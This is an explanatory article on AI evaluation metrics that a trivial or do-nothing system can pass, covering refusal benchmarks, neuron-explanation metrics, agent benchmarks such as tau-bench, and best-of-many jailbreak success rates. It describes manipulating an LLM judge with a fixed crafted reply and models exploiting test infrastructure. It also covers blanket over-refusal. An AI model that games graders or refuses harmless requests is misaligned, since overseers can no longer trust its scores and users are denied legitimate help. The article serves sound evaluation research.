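# Detecting AI safety and interpretability metrics that score perfectly by construction

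## What it means for a score to be fixed in advance

An evaluation metric is a rule that turns an AI system's behaviour or internal activity into a number. Developers and regulators use these numbers to decide whether a chatbot is safe to release, and researchers use them to decide whether they understand how a network works. Most metrics rise and fall with the quality they are meant to track, but some hardly change because they are defined in a way that gives almost any system a high or even perfect score, including systems that lack that quality. This fault is easy to overlook because such a score looks the same on a results page as one that reflects real quality.

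A language model that replies to every message with the same apology that it cannot help will refuse 200 out of 200 harmful requests, for a safety score of 100%. It will also refuse 200 out of 200 harmless requests. If each refusal counts as a verdict that the request was harmful, the model's true positive rate (the share of harmful requests it refuses) is 1, and its true negative rate (the share of harmless requests it answers) is 0. Adding the two rates and subtracting one gives a score that is 1 when the model makes no mistakes and 0 when its verdicts carry no information about the requests. This model scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A model that refuses at random with probability *p* also scores 0, because *p* + (1 − *p*) − 1 = 0, and always refusing is the case where *p* = 1.

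Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, described a model that refuses everything as perfectly harmless and completely useless. Their 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous had the opposite flaw, since a model that complies with everything would score perfectly on them. So they added 200 unsafe prompts that closely resemble the safe ones, pairing a question about killing a Python process (a running computer program) with one about killing a person. A small model from the French company Mistral fully or partly refused only 4 of the 250 safe prompts. It would have looked nearly flawless on those alone, but it also complied with even the most unsafe requests.

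Some evaluators publish one-sided tests. An early safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, checked only for unsafe responses. Its developers had harmless prompts that could have exposed needless refusals, but they lacked the resources to assess the answers, according to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024).

Real models fall between good judgement and blanket refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 openly available models and found that one, Airavata, refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts in one test set and still gave harmful answers to 11.70% of the harmful ones. Across all 21 models, the two failure rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.032). In contrast, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found that among 53 models, those better at refusing harmful requests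 tended to be worse at answering harmless ones. The two results may be compatible, because Al Hasan and Biswas counted harmful answers instead of refusals, and several of their models produced almost none, which leaves little variation to correlate. On either result, a high refusal rate alone is poor evidence that a model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Metrics, claims and null systems

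*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-part scheme from measurement research to separate a score from the claim it is used to support. The data are the passes and failures on individual test items. The claim is that a model with a higher score refuses harmful requests more consistently. The warrant linking the two is the assumption that one attribute, a disposition to refuse harm, produces the passes and failures. The paper's audit of HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts, found this warrant inadequate. A hundred HarmBench items ask for copyrighted text, and whether a model reproduces such text depends mostly on what it memorised in training.

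A *null system* is one built to lack the property the metric is supposed to measure, such as an untrained network, an agent that does nothing, or a model that always gives the same answer. A *degenerate metric* is one on which a system known to lack the property scores about as well as systems thought to have it. The extreme case is a *tautological score*, which follows from the metric's definition for every system the metric can be applied to. The refusal score in the worked case is degenerate but not tautological, because a model that answered everything would score zero.

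Both definitions depend on the claim being made. If the claim is only that the always-refusing model will not give out instructions for a nerve agent, the model has that property and its 100% score is accurate. If the claim is that the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, the model is a null system and the metric is degenerate, even though the test items are the same. The problem arises when people establish the narrow claim and then repeat the broad one. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, lists conflating refusal rates with real-world outcomes among the field's main weaknesses.

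### What psychology contributes

Psychologists faced the same gap between a number and the claim based on it decades earlier, because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) defined a *construct* as an attribute that a researcher postulates and assumes is reflected in test performance. Construct validity is the degree to which the construct, rather than something else, accounts for the scores.

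One check Cronbach and Meehl recommended is to compare groups that should differ. For example, the psychologists Thurstone and Chave compared church members with people who did not attend, using their scale of attitudes toward the church. The scale was not meant to measure attendance, but Cronbach and Meehl wrote that failure to find a difference "would have seriously challenged the test". A null system, such as an untrained network, serves the same purpose as the people who did not attend. It is a cleaner comparison because someone who never attends church may still think warmly of it, whereas an untrained network cannot have learned anything.

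Cronbach and Meehl also warned that a test can separate groups too neatly. An intelligence test item that correlated 0.95 with age among elementary school pupils would be suspect, because it would measure little more than age. Beating a null system is therefore only a minimum requirement, and a metric can meet it while measuring the wrong thing.

Discriminant validity deals with that second danger. Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that a test can be invalid because it correlates too highly with tests of something different. In their example, the memory, comprehension and vocabulary parts of a social intelligence test correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, while each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the matching part of an ordinary test of mental alertness. This left little reason to believe that social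 intelligence was a separate trait. They added that every test score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it, and that tests of unrelated traits can agree because they share a method.

Desai and colleagues found both effects in AI benchmarks. BBQ is a set of questions about social stereotypes. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks. A shared scoring format also predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared subject did.

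A benchmark can measure the wrong thing without being degenerate in general. BBQ accuracy, for example, separates good reasoners from poor ones. To show that it is degenerate as a measure of *bias*, someone would have to build a biased model that reasons well and show that it scores as highly as an unbiased one. Correlations cannot replace that experiment, and they cannot be computed when a score is truly fixed, because they require scores that vary. Desai and colleagues had to drop four of their 56 benchmarks from the analysis because the models' scores were too close together. If every system usually tested scores 100% on a metric, the only informative comparison is with a system outside that group, chosen because it should fail.

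### How much a score should change a belief

Medicine has a standard way to express what a test result is worth. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the condition is present, divided by the probability of the same result if the condition is absent. *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, an overview of medical testing, gives the rule for using it:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

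*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that a likelihood ratio of 1 has no diagnostic value, because the result leaves the odds of having the condition unchanged. The same rule applies to AI systems, where the condition is some property, such as the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and the result is a score above some threshold.

Suppose that 84% of models with the property pass a metric and 80% of models without it also pass. The likelihood ratio is 0.84 / 0.80 = 1.05, so a pass moves someone who began at 50% to 1.05 / 2.05, or about 51%. A stricter metric might pass 80% of models with the property and 4% of those without it. The ratio is then 20, and a pass moves the same person from 50% to 20 / 21, or about 95%. The stricter metric is more informative because far fewer models without the property pass it, even though models with the property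 also pass it slightly less often.

| Share clearing the bar, with the property | Share clearing it, without the property | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a pass, from 50% | Belief after a failure, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 80% | 1.05 | 51% | 44% |
| 80% | 4% | 20 | 95% | 17% |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% | no system fails |

The probability that a model has the property after a pass also depends on how common the property is. If one model in ten has it, a pass with a ratio of 20 raises the probability from 10% to about 69%, and a pass with a ratio of 1.05 raises it to 10.4%.

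The denominator is open to dispute because "without the property" covers many systems besides the null system. An always-refusing model that scores 100% shows that a model can get the score without judgement, but not how many models do. If developers never released anything like it, a high refusal rate would still be some evidence of judgement. This is a fair objection, and the score of one null system does not by itself fix the likelihood ratio. But the objection is weaker wherever someone gains from a high score. In *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, Gal (2024) drew on years of running machine-learning competitions to advise evaluators to always assume that the setting is adversarial, because participants look for the easiest way to a high number. Even if nobody takes an easy route to a high score today, evaluators can't rely on that once the metric decides who wins or which model ships.

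Readers who distrust prior odds can reach much the same conclusion without them. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo distinguishes claims that are probable from claims that have survived a serious attempt to refute them. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2019) argues that a claim has not passed a severe test if researchers did little or nothing that could have refuted it. A metric that every null system passes could not have refuted the claim, so passing it is not a severe test.

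### How scores become fixed

A likelihood ratio can fall to 1, or close to it, for several reasons, and more than one may apply to the same metric.

- A trivial answer earns the score, as when an agent that does nothing passes a test that checks only for damage.
- The evaluator keeps the best of many attempts, so that a single lucky hit among hundreds of tries counts as full success.
- The scale is compressed, with good and mediocre systems crowded together at its ceiling, the top of its range.
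- Information leaks, because the test input contains the answer or a dependable hint to it.
- The scoring is circular: the data, labels or judge that helped to produce or select a result also grade it. (A judge here is the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as a success.)
- The method ignores the model, so that an explanation of a network's decision looks the same after someone replaces the learned weights with random numbers.
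- The fit is flexible enough for anything, and a researcher can match a proposed algorithm to any network, trained or not.

### Three problems that look similar

Some high scores reflect real ability, so a metric's scores are not necessarily fixed in advance just because many models score near the maximum. Stewart and colleagues found that 81 models passed, on average, between 92% and 94% of the items in three sets of harmful prompts, one of which was the unsafe half of XSTest. A model that complied with every request would fail that half, so the scores are not tautological, and they probably support the narrow claim that most of the models decline plainly dangerous requests. But a model that refused every request would match or beat them all, so the unsafe half alone cannot support the broader claim that the models judge well which requests to refuse. An evaluator also needs the safe half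 to tell the models apart.

Contamination means training a system on the test data. In Gal's example, a program learns to find brain tumours from a set of scans and is then tested on those same scans. It can score perfectly from memory and fail on the next patient. The fault is in the program's training, and the metric may be sound, since an unskilled program that had never seen the scans would score badly. Testing on new items made the same way usually shows whether a high score comes from contamination or from the test's design, because only a memorised score drops on them. If the question writers always put the right answer first, a program that always picks the first answer will also do well on their next hundred questions.

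Red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses, makes this distinction harder to draw. Gal imagines testing a cooking assistant with two questions, one about lifting chips out of hot oil and one about taking a cake from the oven. An attacker who tells the assistant that the kitchen has no utensils gets one dangerous answer out of two. Adding that there are no oven gloves raises the score to two out of two. The assistant hasn't memorised the questions, but the attacker has fitted the prompt to them, and a new question about peeling potatoes may well get a safe reply. Gal treats this as contamination by the attacker and proposes the usual remedy of searching for the prompt on one set of questions and reporting results on another. But if the attacker can write unlimited new prompts for every new question, and any dangerous answer counts as a success, fresh questions no longer lower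 the score because the counting rule produces it.

Contamination can make a score as uninformative as a faulty definition does. If every available model has memorised a test, models without the ability score as well as those with it, so the likelihood ratio falls to 1 even though the metric's definition is unchanged.

An agent that looks for flaws in its grader poses another kind of problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a report by the evaluation group METR on advanced models that exploited the testing infrastructure or visible test cases instead of doing the intended task. Gal compares this to Volkswagen, whose cars switched to a low-pollution mode in the laboratory but emitted nitrogen oxides on the road at 40 times the level allowed in the United States. The emissions test was not degenerate, because an ordinary dirty engine, the null system here, would have failed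 it, and passing took deliberate engineering.

One naive safety rule for Gal's tumour competition would have penalised programs only for marking healthy tissue as tumour. Under that rule, a program that reports "no tumour" on every scan gets a perfect score. A contestant who submitted it on purpose would be exploiting the grader, but a broken program that produced only blank output would score just as well. The metric is therefore degenerate, whether or not anyone noticed the loophole or intended to use it. Fixing it means changing what the metric rewards, for instance by also requiring the program to find the tumours that are there. Locking down the test computer might have stopped the models in METR's report, but it would not prevent a blank output from scoring perfectly here.

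## Metrics that an empty or trivial answer can satisfy

The tumour rule that gives a blank report full marks is a *one-sided metric*, meaning it penalises one kind of error and ignores the opposite kind. An answer can always avoid the penalised error by committing the ignored one as often as possible. If the tumour rule penalised only missed tumours instead, a program could get full marks by marking the whole of every scan. An evaluator who tests only blank answers will catch the first version of the rule but miss the second.

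### Explanations that are too broad or too narrow

Interpretability researchers often try to describe what a single neuron in a network responds to. The neuron produces a number, its activation, for each input. A good description fits the inputs that activate the neuron and no others. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active only on pets. The test set has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three.

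Recall is the share of pictures activating the neuron that also fit the description. Precision is the share of pictures fitting the description that also activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that do both, divided by the number that do at least one.

| Description | Pictures it fits | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
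| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet (correct) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is 1 for both "pet" and "animal". Since all six pictures show animals, "animal" is a trivial answer that gives no information about when the neuron is active. It would also get a recall of 1 for a neuron that responded only to flamingos or at random. Precision has the opposite weakness. It is 1 for "dog" and "cat" as well as "pet", and it would be 1 for a description that fitted only one activating picture out of thousands. With IoU, a description that is too broad increases the denominator and one that is too narrow reduces the numerator, so only "pet" scores 1.

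The weakness of recall matters in practice because people usually check a neuron's description by showing human raters the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly and asking whether the description fits. Oikarinen and colleagues prove that this procedure computes recall. The raters never see the inputs that leave the neuron inactive, so they can't notice if the description fits those too.

### Two tests for one-sidedness

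Oikarinen and colleagues built a framework, NeuronEval, to compare metrics on equal terms. It reduces an evaluation to two lists of numbers, one for the neuron's activation on each input and the other for whether the description fits that input. The second list may come from human raters, a labelled dataset or a language model. A metric is a formula that compares the two lists. The framework covers 18 metrics and variants.

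Both tests start from the correct description of a neuron and damage it. The missing-labels test changes each 1 in the description's list of 1s and 0s to 0 with probability one half, which makes the description too narrow. The extra-labels test changes randomly chosen 0s to 1s until the list has about twice as many 1s as before, which makes it too broad. A usable metric should give a lower score in both cases, and any drop over 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 counts. A metric passes if its score drops for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on real networks and on simulated neurons that match a concept exactly.

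Only five of the 18 pass:

- IoU
- the F1-score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall
- Pearson correlation
- cosine similarity
- AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall

Recall fell for 98.66% of real neurons when labels were missing and for none when there were extra labels. Precision fell for 99.81% when there were extra labels, but for only 45.73% when labels were missing.

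Most of the less obvious failures involve rarely active neurons. For example, a neuron might respond to 5 inputs out of 10,000 and have three candidate descriptions: the correct one, one that fits the right 5 inputs and 5 wrong ones, and an empty one that fits nothing. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the description and the neuron agree. AUROC is the probability that a random activating input fits the description better than a random non-activating one, with ties counting as half.

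| Description | Accuracy | AUROC | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice as broad | 0.9995 | 0.99975 | 0.5 |
| Empty | 0.9995 | 0.5 | 0 |

The empty description is 99.95% accurate because it is right about the 9,995 of 10,000 inputs that leave the neuron inactive. AUROC is low for the empty description but barely drops for the broad one. Accuracy and AUROC both failed the extra-labels test. Rarely active units are common in interpretability, and researchers train some tools, such as sparse autoencoders, to produce them.

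The choice of test inputs can also turn a two-sided metric into a one-sided one. In the extra-labels test, Pearson correlation dropped for 99.92% of real neurons when the evaluators sampled inputs evenly, but for only 60.26% when they drew half the sample from the inputs that activated the neuron most. The second sample left out most of the inputs that would have revealed an overly broad description. Some early work that used language models to explain neurons sampled inputs this way.

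Passing or failing these two tests does not settle whether a metric is useful. Oikarinen and colleagues also measured how reliably each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, using neurons whose function they already knew. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1, and recall scored 0.67. Precision fails the missing-labels test but scored 0.80, almost the same as IoU at 0.81, probably because most of the incorrect descriptions named something unrelated and few were narrower versions of the right answer. Precision may therefore be adequate for choosing from a fixed list. It is risky when a person or program writes new descriptions to raise the score, because very narrow ones are easy to write.

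### Representations that lose most of the information

Precision's weakness also appears in research on disentanglement, which aims for networks whose internal numbers, or codes, each track one underlying factor, such as an object's size or position. Researchers test for this on artificial data, where they know the true factors. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) examined the metrics used in these tests. They built the codes by hand instead of training a network, so any misleading score had to come from the metric.

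In a review of 62 papers, the most common metric was the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which 25 of them used. MCC pairs codes with factors one to one and averages the correlations within the pairs. Suppose there are ten independent factors, and the network copies one perfectly and discards the other nine. MCC is then 1, because the only pair has a correlation of 1. *R*², which measures how much of the variation in all ten factors a fitted predictor can recover from the codes, is about 0.1.

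Joshi and colleagues report inconsistent results for a third metric, DCI-D, which fits a predictor for each factor and checks whether each code matters for only one factor. In their opening summary, DCI-D is perfect when nine of ten factors are lost, but in their detailed results it falls steadily as factors disappear, and only MCC stays at 1. MCC is therefore the safer example of a metric that ignores lost factors. Either result for DCI-D seems possible, depending on how the software assigns importance. If the software treats the one surviving code as important only for its own factor, DCI-D does not penalise the nine missing factors. But the predictors for those nine have only that code to use, and if the software treats it as important for them too, the score drops.

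Replacing MCC with *R*² brings other problems. A network that mixes all the factors still gets a perfect *R*² if the predictor can separate them again. *R*² can also be lower when a network omits a redundant factor. In an electrical circuit, voltage is current multiplied by resistance, so a network that keeps current and resistance loses no information by dropping voltage. When Joshi and colleagues dropped a factor that two others jointly determined, the codes got a lower *R*² even though they had lost no information.

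### Agents that do nothing

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested a null system, a chatbot that gives the same reply to every prompt, on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges which of two replies is better. The fixed reply had nothing to do with the prompts, yet it won 86.5% of the comparisons after an adjustment for length. Its text imitated the layout of the judge's instructions so that the judge would misread the comparison, and an automated search refined the wording. The experiment showed that an attacker could manipulate the judge, which is a different fault from a scoring rule that any fixed reply would satisfy.

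*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers' reports on their strongest systems have since put more emphasis on agents that edit code, use a terminal or browse the web. Agent benchmarks typically check the outcome of a task instead of asking a judge which reply is better. There is then no preference judge to manipulate, but some of these checks give credit to an agent that simply stops.

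The clearest case is tau-bench, which tests customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran an agent that did nothing. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% of airline tasks that an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o had passed.

These percentages follow from tau-bench's tasks and how it scores them. In one task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable and refuse. The scoring program compares the final state of the database with the correct state and, for some tasks, also searches the agent's replies for required text. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, and this task has no required text, so an agent that does nothing, without even reading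 the customer's message, also passes. Deliberately impossible requests like this make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, exactly the shares that the do-nothing agent passed.

Tau-bench can also report a stricter measure of reliability, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of several attempts at the same task. This measure favors the do-nothing agent even more, because that agent behaves identically every time and keeps its 38% however many attempts the evaluator requires. A real agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so its score can only stay level or fall as the number of attempts rises.

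Zhu and colleagues also tried the opposite extreme, an agent that prints everything in the database. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. The additional passes came from tasks where the program looks for a particular string, such as "4", anywhere in the reply. This check has the same weakness as recall because it penalises missing text but not surplus text. The full database here corresponds to "animal".

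Other benchmarks in the same audit accepted trivial answers for different reasons. WebArena tests agents on websites, and its language model judge accepted an empty reply on tasks whose correct answer is "N/A". CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, includes an attack in which the agent makes a database pause and infers hidden information from the delay. The benchmark checked for this attack by looking for the command SLEEP in the database log, so an agent could pass by writing the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never ran the command. This flaw inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

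A program that ignores its input and returns a constant can pass some of the correctness tests in KernelBench, a benchmark for programs written for graphics processors. KernelBench runs each program on random inputs and compares the results with a correct program's, but Zhu and colleagues point out that some of the functions hardly respond to those inputs. One of them applies softmax, which turns a list of *n* numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, and then takes the average, which is always 1/*n*. Another subtracts 2 from each input and replaces negative results with zero, so it returns only zeros if the random inputs lie between 0 and 1.

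An empty answer can receive full marks even when it fails the benchmark's own validity check. Shao and colleagues describe a task in WildClawBench that asks for a summary of a book chapter. The agent opened the chapter and stopped without writing anything, though it was not trying to exploit the benchmark. A built-in check marked the submission as invalid, but the scoring program did not use the result and awarded full marks. When the researchers applied the check before scoring, the score fell by 1.00, the full range of the scale. This is a single run from a batch they had selected because it looked suspicious, so it shows that the fault exists but not that it is common.

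### A minimum condition for a headline metric

Engineers at EPAM Systems, a software company, found the same problem in their own work using language models to translate database programs from Oracle's system to PostgreSQL, a free alternative. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) reports that an empty migration, with no translated code, outscored their agent on every headline metric they had published up to that point.

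One of those metrics compared what each translated unit printed with what the original printed. It gave two empty sequences a similarity of 1.0, which is reasonable because they are identical. But the original Oracle programs printed nothing for 11 of the first 20 units the engineers selected for testing. An empty migration therefore scores 1.0 on those 11 and averages at least 0.55 (11/20) across all 20. When the engineers counted only nontrivial exact matches, their agent had none on the 20 units until the fifth fix to its prompt.

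Another metric was the share of translations that PostgreSQL accepted without an error. PostgreSQL accepts the body of a function without checking that the tables and other objects it refers to exist, so code wrapped in a function can pass even if it would fail when run. About 78% of the "ok" verdicts involved no such check, so they were not evidence that the code would run. The agent's translations had seemed to load about 6 percentage points less often than a set of reference translations. Among the verdicts where PostgreSQL did check that the objects existed, the gap shrank to 0.45 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

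Grynets and colleagues responded with a rule about which metrics may serve as headlines. Let *f* be the metric. The null agent is one that does nothing, such as an empty migration, an empty answer or a run in which the agent uses no tools. The reference agent is a real one. The metric is admissible only if

*f*(null agent) + *ε* ≤ *f*(reference agent), with *ε* > 0

The real agent must beat the null agent by some positive margin. The engineers also forbid automatic optimisation of any metric that fails this condition. For example, a program that adjusted prompts to raise PostgreSQL's acceptance rate would have learned to hide statements inside functions.

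Tau-bench's airline score fails the condition with the GPT-4o agent as the reference, because an empty answer scores 38%, and 38% plus any positive margin exceeds the agent's 35%. With a reference agent that passed 80% of the tasks, the metric would be admissible, although an empty answer would still score 38%. The condition identifies metrics that cannot support even a basic comparison, but a metric that meets it may still give an empty answer a large part of the possible score.

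The condition can also fail for a legitimate reason. An agent that cancels the wrong customers' flights is worse than one that does nothing, and a good metric should rank it lower. So a null agent's win is evidence against the metric only if there are independent grounds for thinking the reference agent has the ability in question. The engineers could check this by running the original programs on a real Oracle database. By that check, 108 of 216 translated units were demonstrably correct, whereas an empty migration contains no translated units.

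### When doing nothing is the right answer

A defender of tau-bench could object that the do-nothing agent deserves its points, because the customer is not entitled to the refund, the agent did not grant it, and the database ends in the correct state. The benchmark needs tasks where the right decision is to refuse, since an agent that can't resist a customer's demands would be a liability to an airline.

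The objection is right about the tasks. Removing them would make tau-bench worse, because an agent that approved every request would then face no penalty. However, this does not justify the scoring. The benchmark is meant to measure whether an agent can deal with customers while following the airline's rules. An agent that looks up a ticket, applies the rule and explains the refusal gives evidence of that ability, unlike one that never replies to the customer. Both leave the database unchanged, so a score based only on the database cannot tell them apart. The do-nothing agent would deserve its points if the benchmark were meant to measure only whether an agent avoids unauthorised changes.

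One fix is to score the possible and impossible tasks separately. A set of 100 airline tasks in tau-bench's proportions would have 38 impossible requests and 62 possible ones. The table's last column combines the two pass rates using the harmonic mean, as the F1-score does for precision and recall.

| Agent | Impossible requests passed | Possible requests passed | Overall score | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
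| Does nothing | 100% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| Never refuses | 0% | 56% | 35% | 0% |
| Equally good at both | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

The overall score ranks the do-nothing agent first and does not distinguish between the other two. The harmonic mean is zero for any agent with a pass rate of zero on either side. That may be too harsh on the agent that never refuses, since it completes more than half of the possible requests, and an airline with few improper requests might prefer it. Publishing both pass rates lets readers weigh them according to their own priorities.

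Even with separate rates for possible and impossible requests, an agent that does nothing gets full credit on the impossible ones. An agent that handles easy bookings well and crashes on anything unusual would look good at refusing. One fix is to require evidence from within the task, such as the agent looking up the ticket and telling the customer why it could not be refunded. Searching for a required phrase isn't enough, because an agent that prints the whole database might include the phrase by accident. Another option is to pair each impossible request with an almost identical possible one, as XSTest pairs unsafe prompts with safe ones, and give credit only when the agent handles both correctly. An agent that always stays silent or always approves requests would then get no credit.

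An evaluator who cannot change the scoring, perhaps because years of published results depend on it, can still report the null system's score next to the others. Zhu and colleagues recommend this in their checklist for agent benchmarks and demonstrate it on BIRD, a test of writing database queries, where an agent that does nothing scores 0%. On tau-bench's airline tasks, such an agent scores 38%. A score of 40% is therefore 40 percentage points above doing nothing on BIRD, but only 2 points above it on the airline tasks.

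A null baseline is useful even for two-sided metrics, because their lowest realistic score is often above zero. A description that fits every input, such as "anything", has an IoU equal to the share of inputs that activate the neuron. That share was 0.5 for the pets neuron, and it would be 0.9 for a neuron that responds to 90% of inputs. An IoU of 0.9 would be excellent for a rarely active neuron, but for this one it would only match the score of "anything".

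The baseline also depends on the amount of data. Joshi and colleagues got an MCC of 0.83 from codes that were pure noise, using as many codes as true factors and twice as many samples as codes. With so few samples, some noise correlates with each factor by chance, and MCC uses the best matches. They advise against relying on MCC when there is more than one code for every ten samples, and recommend running every metric on random or constant codes with the same dimensions as the real ones.

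A low score from one trivial system doesn't rule out a higher score from another. On tau-bench's retail tasks, an agent that does nothing scores 6%, while one that prints the whole database scores 9.6%.

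## Metrics that keep the best of many attempts

Tau-bench's stricter measure gives credit only when an agent succeeds in all of several attempts. Red teams often do the opposite and count a goal as achieved if any attempt succeeds, so the score can only stay level or rise as attempts are added. Their main reported result is usually the *attack success rate*, which is the share of harmful goals, not of attacks, for which a judge decided that the red team had succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that researchers can raise this rate simply by making success on each goal easier.

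### How retries raise a score

Suppose that each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *K* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, this is 1 − 0.99^392, or 0.98.

| Success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
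|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |

On a single attempt, a model that complies half the time has an attack success rate 50 times that of a model that complies 1% of the time. After 392 attempts, the rates are 100% and 98%. With enough attempts, every model whose *p* is above zero ends up near 100%. For the same reason, a success rate of zero after one attempt per goal is weak evidence that a model would resist an attacker who makes hundreds.

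Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own attack method and 0.31 for an established one, against a version of Meta's Llama 2 chat model. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the new method drew 392 replies to each request, while the established method drew one. A scoring program then picked the most promising of the 392 for the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new medical treatment with three-year survival under the standard one.

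If every request had the same *p*, a method that worked on only 0.56% of attempts would reach 0.89 in 392 tries. So a score of 0.89 is not evidence that the new method is better per attempt than one that succeeds 31% of the time on its only try. A fairer test would have given the established method 392 tries too.

### When some requests are harder than others

Because requests differ in difficulty, putting an average into the formula can mislead. Suppose two models each answer harmful requests on 20% of single attempts. The first always answers 20 of 100 requests and never answers the other 80, so its score after 49 attempts is still 20%. The second has a 20% chance of answering any of the 100 on each attempt, so its score after 49 attempts is practically 100%. For a given average, retries raise the score most when every request has the same chance of being answered.

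Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they reran the experiment on Llama 2 with 49 replies per request at each setting. The settings control how much the model's replies vary between tries. The success rate on a single attempt (the one-shot rate) stayed near 0.2 except at the most variable settings, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose as the replies became more varied. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, but more went from almost no chance of success to a small one. The one-shot rate of about 0.2 is below the established method's 0.31, although the two figures come from separate experiments.

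In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the single *p* with a beta distribution, which describes how the probability of success varies across requests. In their model, the share of requests with no success after *N* attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^−*α*. The exponent *α* is small when many requests have a success probability close to zero. If *α* is 0.4 and half the requests have produced no success after 100 attempts, about 20% will still have produced none after 1,000. If all requests shared one *p*, only 0.1% would be left.

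With 100 attempts per request, this model predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. Feng and colleagues also found that, against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method was behind another on the first attempt but ahead by the fifteenth. A ranking of attack methods may therefore change with the number of attempts.

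### The plain request as a null system

Showing that an attack method works requires comparing it with a null system, which here is the original harmful request, sent unchanged. Evaluators often include this baseline but send the request only once, while giving the attack method dozens of tries. Chu and colleagues did this in a large evaluation of 17 attack methods. Chouldechova and colleagues took the 160 requests from that evaluation and sent each one, unchanged, 50 times to Llama 2 7B.

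| What was sent to Llama 2 7B | Attempts per request | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1 | 0.31 |
| Plain request | 50 | 0.83 |
| Best reported attack method | about 50 | 0.88 |

The last row is 57 percentage points above the first, but the attack method accounts for only 5 of those points, the gap between the middle and last rows. Most of the other methods scored below 0.6 on this model, less than plain repetition. The comparison is not exact, because the 0.83 comes from a different judge, though Chouldechova and colleagues expect the two judges to agree on most replies. The 0.83 also doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because some of the 160 requests are harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

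Chouldechova and colleagues had also set the model to give unusually varied replies, so a critic could say that plain repetition would achieve much less in ordinary use. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, kept the default setting of a common program for running models. They sent 50 harmful requests unchanged to Llama 2 7B. With one attempt each, none succeeded. With 100 attempts each, 25 of the 50 did, according to a judge that scores how specific and convincing a reply is. Two cruder judges put the figure at 40 and 50. (Retries multiply a judge's mistakes too: one that wrongly passes 1% of failed replies would credit 39.5% of goals after 50 failures on each.)

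### A ranking that reversed

The same study shows how much the number of attempts can affect a comparison between two attack methods. Nguyen and colleagues ran both on the same 50 requests to Vicuna, another small open model, first with the methods' original budgets and then with at most five replies each.

| | Original budget | Success rate | Revised budget | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
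| First method | 1 reply | 32% | 5 replies | 66% |
| Second method | up to 25 replies | 64% | up to 5 replies | 16% |

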